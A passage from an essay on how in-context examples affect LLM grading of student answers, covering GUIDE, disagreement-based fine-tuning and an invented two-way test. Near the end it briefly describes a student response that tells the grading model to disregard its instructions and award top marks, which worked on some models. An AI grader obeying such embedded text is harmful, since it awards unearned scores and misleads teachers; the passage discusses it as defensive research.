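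Part of the pattern may have a simpler cause, which is that lenient grading produces little error when nearly every answer is right. The assistants' average score was 0.96 out of 1 on the "trivial" questions and 0.40 on the hard ones. A grader that gave every answer full marks would score the trivial questions only 0.04 too high on average, but the hard ones 0.60 too high. This explains the open-ended questions less well, because their average was 0.90, but there were only two of them.

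A better test would compare answers to the same question. If the suggestion is right, the models should be most lenient with the wrong answers that least resemble any example, and adding the rubric should lower those answers' scores the most.

### Marking the boundary between scores

Most prompts can't include an example of every kind of answer, so the choice of examples matters. GUIDE, the method from *Optimizing In-Context Demonstrations for LLM-based Automated Grading* that pairs similar responses with different scores, builds its set of examples as follows:

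1. A language model writes a reason for the score of each graded response, unless an expert has already written one.
2. The method tries 32 sets of 4 to 16 examples on a separate group of graded responses. It starts with random sets, then changes the best set so far by adding or swapping in responses that are similar to one already there but have a neighbouring score. A statistical model predicts which changes are worth trying.
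3. It keeps the most accurate set. If sets tie, it takes the one with more of these boundary pairs, then the one with fewer examples.
4. With that set as a guide, the language model rewrites the reasons to explain why each response deserves its score and not the one above or below. The process runs for five rounds.

The researchers used GPT-4o-mini and report a typical cost of $5 to $8 per question. They compared GUIDE with several other ways of choosing examples, including similarity retrieval, which finds the most similar graded responses for each target:

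| Accuracy | Physics | Chemistry | Teacher education |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity retrieval | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| Expert examples, where available | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.59 |
| GUIDE | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.71 |

On both datasets with expert examples, a fixed set of those examples did better than examples retrieved by similarity. This could be because the model copies the score of the most similarly worded example, which may differ from the score the response should get. GUIDE's boundary pairs, which are similar responses with different scores, should make this copying less likely.

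GUIDE's lead over the next best method, BRIDGE, is less certain. On the chemistry data, GUIDE had an accuracy of 0.80 and BRIDGE had 0.76. The test set had about 140 responses, so the difference is about six responses. The paper also doesn't report separate figures for the effects of the boundary pairs and the rewritten reasons.

These gains are on borderline responses, which are often ordinary. GUIDE pairs responses only if their texts and reasons are very similar, so it would rarely pair an off-topic essay with an on-topic one. A test developer could write such a pair by hand, keeping the length and style the same. Another pair could contrast a correct answer with a wrong one that uses the same rare method.

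Another approach is to look for responses that are hard for a model to score. In *Learning from Scoring Disagreements*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) scored a set of training responses with two versions of a model, one fine-tuned on human scores and the other given three scored examples in its prompt. They collected the responses where the two versions disagreed most and those where the fine-tuned version's score was furthest from the human score. They then trained a small add-on to the fine-tuned model on these responses.

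The cut-off for disagreement was the average score difference plus a multiple of the standard deviation. For example, if scores differ by 0.4 points on average with a standard deviation of 0.6, a multiple of 1 selects responses whose scores differ by more than 1 point.

This table gives QWK on SciEntsBank, a public collection of science answers:

| | New answers | New questions | New subject areas |
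|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B with three examples | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.32 |
| Qwen3-4B, fine-tuned | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| The same, with extra training on hard responses | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.62 |

The extra training helped a little, but most of the improvement over the prompted model came from ordinary fine-tuning. On new questions, Chen and colleagues' method had the highest accuracy but a lower QWK than the larger fine-tuned model, although they write that it led all others.

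The hard responses in the study include some atypical ones, such as disconnected words or symbols that contain part of the right answer. But the published results don't separate these from other hard responses. The method also changes the model's parameters rather than choosing examples for a prompt. Someone writing a prompt could still use its first step, comparing scores with and without examples, to find the responses whose scores depend most on the examples and check those first.

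### A two-way test

None of these three grading studies added an off-topic or creative example to a prompt and compared its effect on ordinary and atypical responses. That comparison requires at least two responses and three prompts. The scores below are invented and use a scale of 1 to 5. The ordinary response deserves a 3 and the off-topic one a 1.

| Expected score | No examples | Ordinary examples | Ordinary examples plus an off-topic one |
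|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary response | 3.1 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Fluent off-topic response | 3.4 | 3.6 | 1.8 |

Let D be the ordinary examples, e the added off-topic example, a the atypical response and o the ordinary one. The effect of interest is a difference between two differences:

[S(a, D + e) − S(a, D)] − [S(o, D + e) − S(o, D)] = (1.8 − 3.6) − (3.0 − 3.0) = −1.8

The added example lowered the off-topic response's score by 1.8 points more than the ordinary response's. It didn't simply make the model harsher, since that would have lowered both scores. The ordinary examples alone made the scoring slightly worse, raising the off-topic response's score from 3.4 to 3.6.

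Chen and colleagues' disagreement signal would probably miss this response if the tester compared only the first two columns, because the scores of 3.4 and 3.6 hardly differ. Both scores are far too high. Chen and colleagues acknowledge a similar limitation when both models have systematic biases.

The next step is to find out what it is about the added example that lowers the score. The tester can replace it, keeping the same position in the prompt:

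| Added example | Off-topic response |
|---|---|
| None | 3.6 |
| Off-topic essay with a score of 1 | 1.8 |
| Weak on-topic essay with a score of 1 | 3.3 |
| Off-topic essay with a score of 4 | 3.9 |

A weak on-topic example lowers the target's score by only 0.3, so another low score in the prompt doesn't explain most of the fall. Giving the off-topic essay a 4 raises the target's score, so the score attached to the example matters. A fall in both cases could have meant that the off-topic text alone made the model give more weight to the topic.

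To divide the shift between the off-topic example and the ordinary ones, the tester also needs a prompt with only the off-topic example. Suppose the off-topic response scores 2.6 with this prompt. The off-topic example then lowers the score by 0.8 on its own and by 1.8 alongside the ordinary examples. The extra 1.0 comes from combining them, perhaps because the ordinary examples show the model what an on-topic essay looks like. The total shift from the score with no examples is −1.6, which the Shapley values divide into −1.3 for the off-topic example and −0.3 for the ordinary ones. The tester should also report all four scores, because the ordinary examples raise the score when the off-topic one is absent, despite their negative Shapley value.

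Copying the example's low score could produce the same result as learning a rule. If the added example and the target are both about football, the model may just be giving football essays a low score. The tester should also try essays on other wrong topics. If the score of an essay about holidays falls from 3.6 to 2.0, the model has probably learned to check the topic. If it falls only to 3.5, the model has probably copied.

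The test also needs a creative but correct response. Suppose a response that deserves a 5 scores 4.2 without examples, 4.0 with the ordinary examples and 2.9 after the tester adds the off-topic example. The model has become better at spotting off-topic essays but now penalises a good answer for being different. Adding a creative example with a score of 5 might bring the answer back to 4.1. The tester would then have to run the off-topic response through the model again, because the new example could raise its score too.

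A single response of each kind isn't enough. If the difference between the two shifts has a standard deviation of 1 point across pairs of responses, 25 pairs would give a standard error of 0.2, which is small enough to confirm an effect of 1.8 points but not one of 0.3.

The tester should also use several off-topic examples. Oli, Banjade and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Assessment of Students' Code Comprehension using LLMs*, averaged their results over three sets of examples because they suspected that the models fitted particular examples too closely. Such overfitting would be a serious problem for a prompt with only one off-topic essay.

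The number and order of examples may matter too. *When Context Sticks* (2026) describes a design that gives small models up to 20 examples of one type of function, followed by up to 20 of another. A similar test of grading could vary the number of ordinary example essays before a single off-topic one, to see whether a long run of ordinary essays weakens the off-topic essay's effect.

### What explaining the examples can reveal

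Casabianca and colleagues suggested that explaining the effect of examples could help show how a model treats atypical responses. They did not test this, but the invented case shows where such an explanation would be useful. If ordinary examples raise the score of an off-topic essay, an investigator can find which one is responsible and replace it. If an off-topic example lowers the score of a creative answer, the investigator can trace the lower score to that example.

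But the examples may explain only a small part of the error. The off-topic response deserved a 1, but it scored 3.6 with ordinary examples and 3.4 without any. The examples therefore account for 0.2 points of the 2.6-point error, or about 8%. The rest comes from the model's training, the rubric and instructions, or the response itself, so even a perfect attribution to the examples would not explain it.

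An attribution also can't measure the effect of an example that isn't in the prompt. Analysing the three-column test's middle prompt would show that the ordinary examples had little effect on the off-topic response's score, but not that one more example could lower it by 1.8 points. To learn that, the investigator has to add the example and score the response again.

The text of an atypical response can itself affect its score. Casabianca and colleagues tried a response that told the model to disregard its instructions and give the highest score, which worked on some models but not others. Removing that instruction from the response would show its effect directly, whereas removing examples from the prompt might change nothing. Casabianca and colleagues recommend fine-tuning on such responses with a score of 0. Putting one in the prompt as an example would be easier to try, but the prompt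 would then contain the instruction the model is supposed to ignore, so the tester should check that ordinary scores stay the same.

A small score shift is also hard to interpret on its own. A model that already gives random letters a 1 can't go any lower, so an example of random letters would have no visible effect. But a small shift could also come from a model that gives a fluent off-topic essay a 3.4 with or without examples. To tell these cases apart, the investigator needs to know what score the response deserves.

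For the same reason, the test covers only the kinds of response that someone thought to include. A model that scores off-topic essays correctly after seeing an example of one may still give a memorised template a high score, and no explanation of the off-topic scores would reveal this error.
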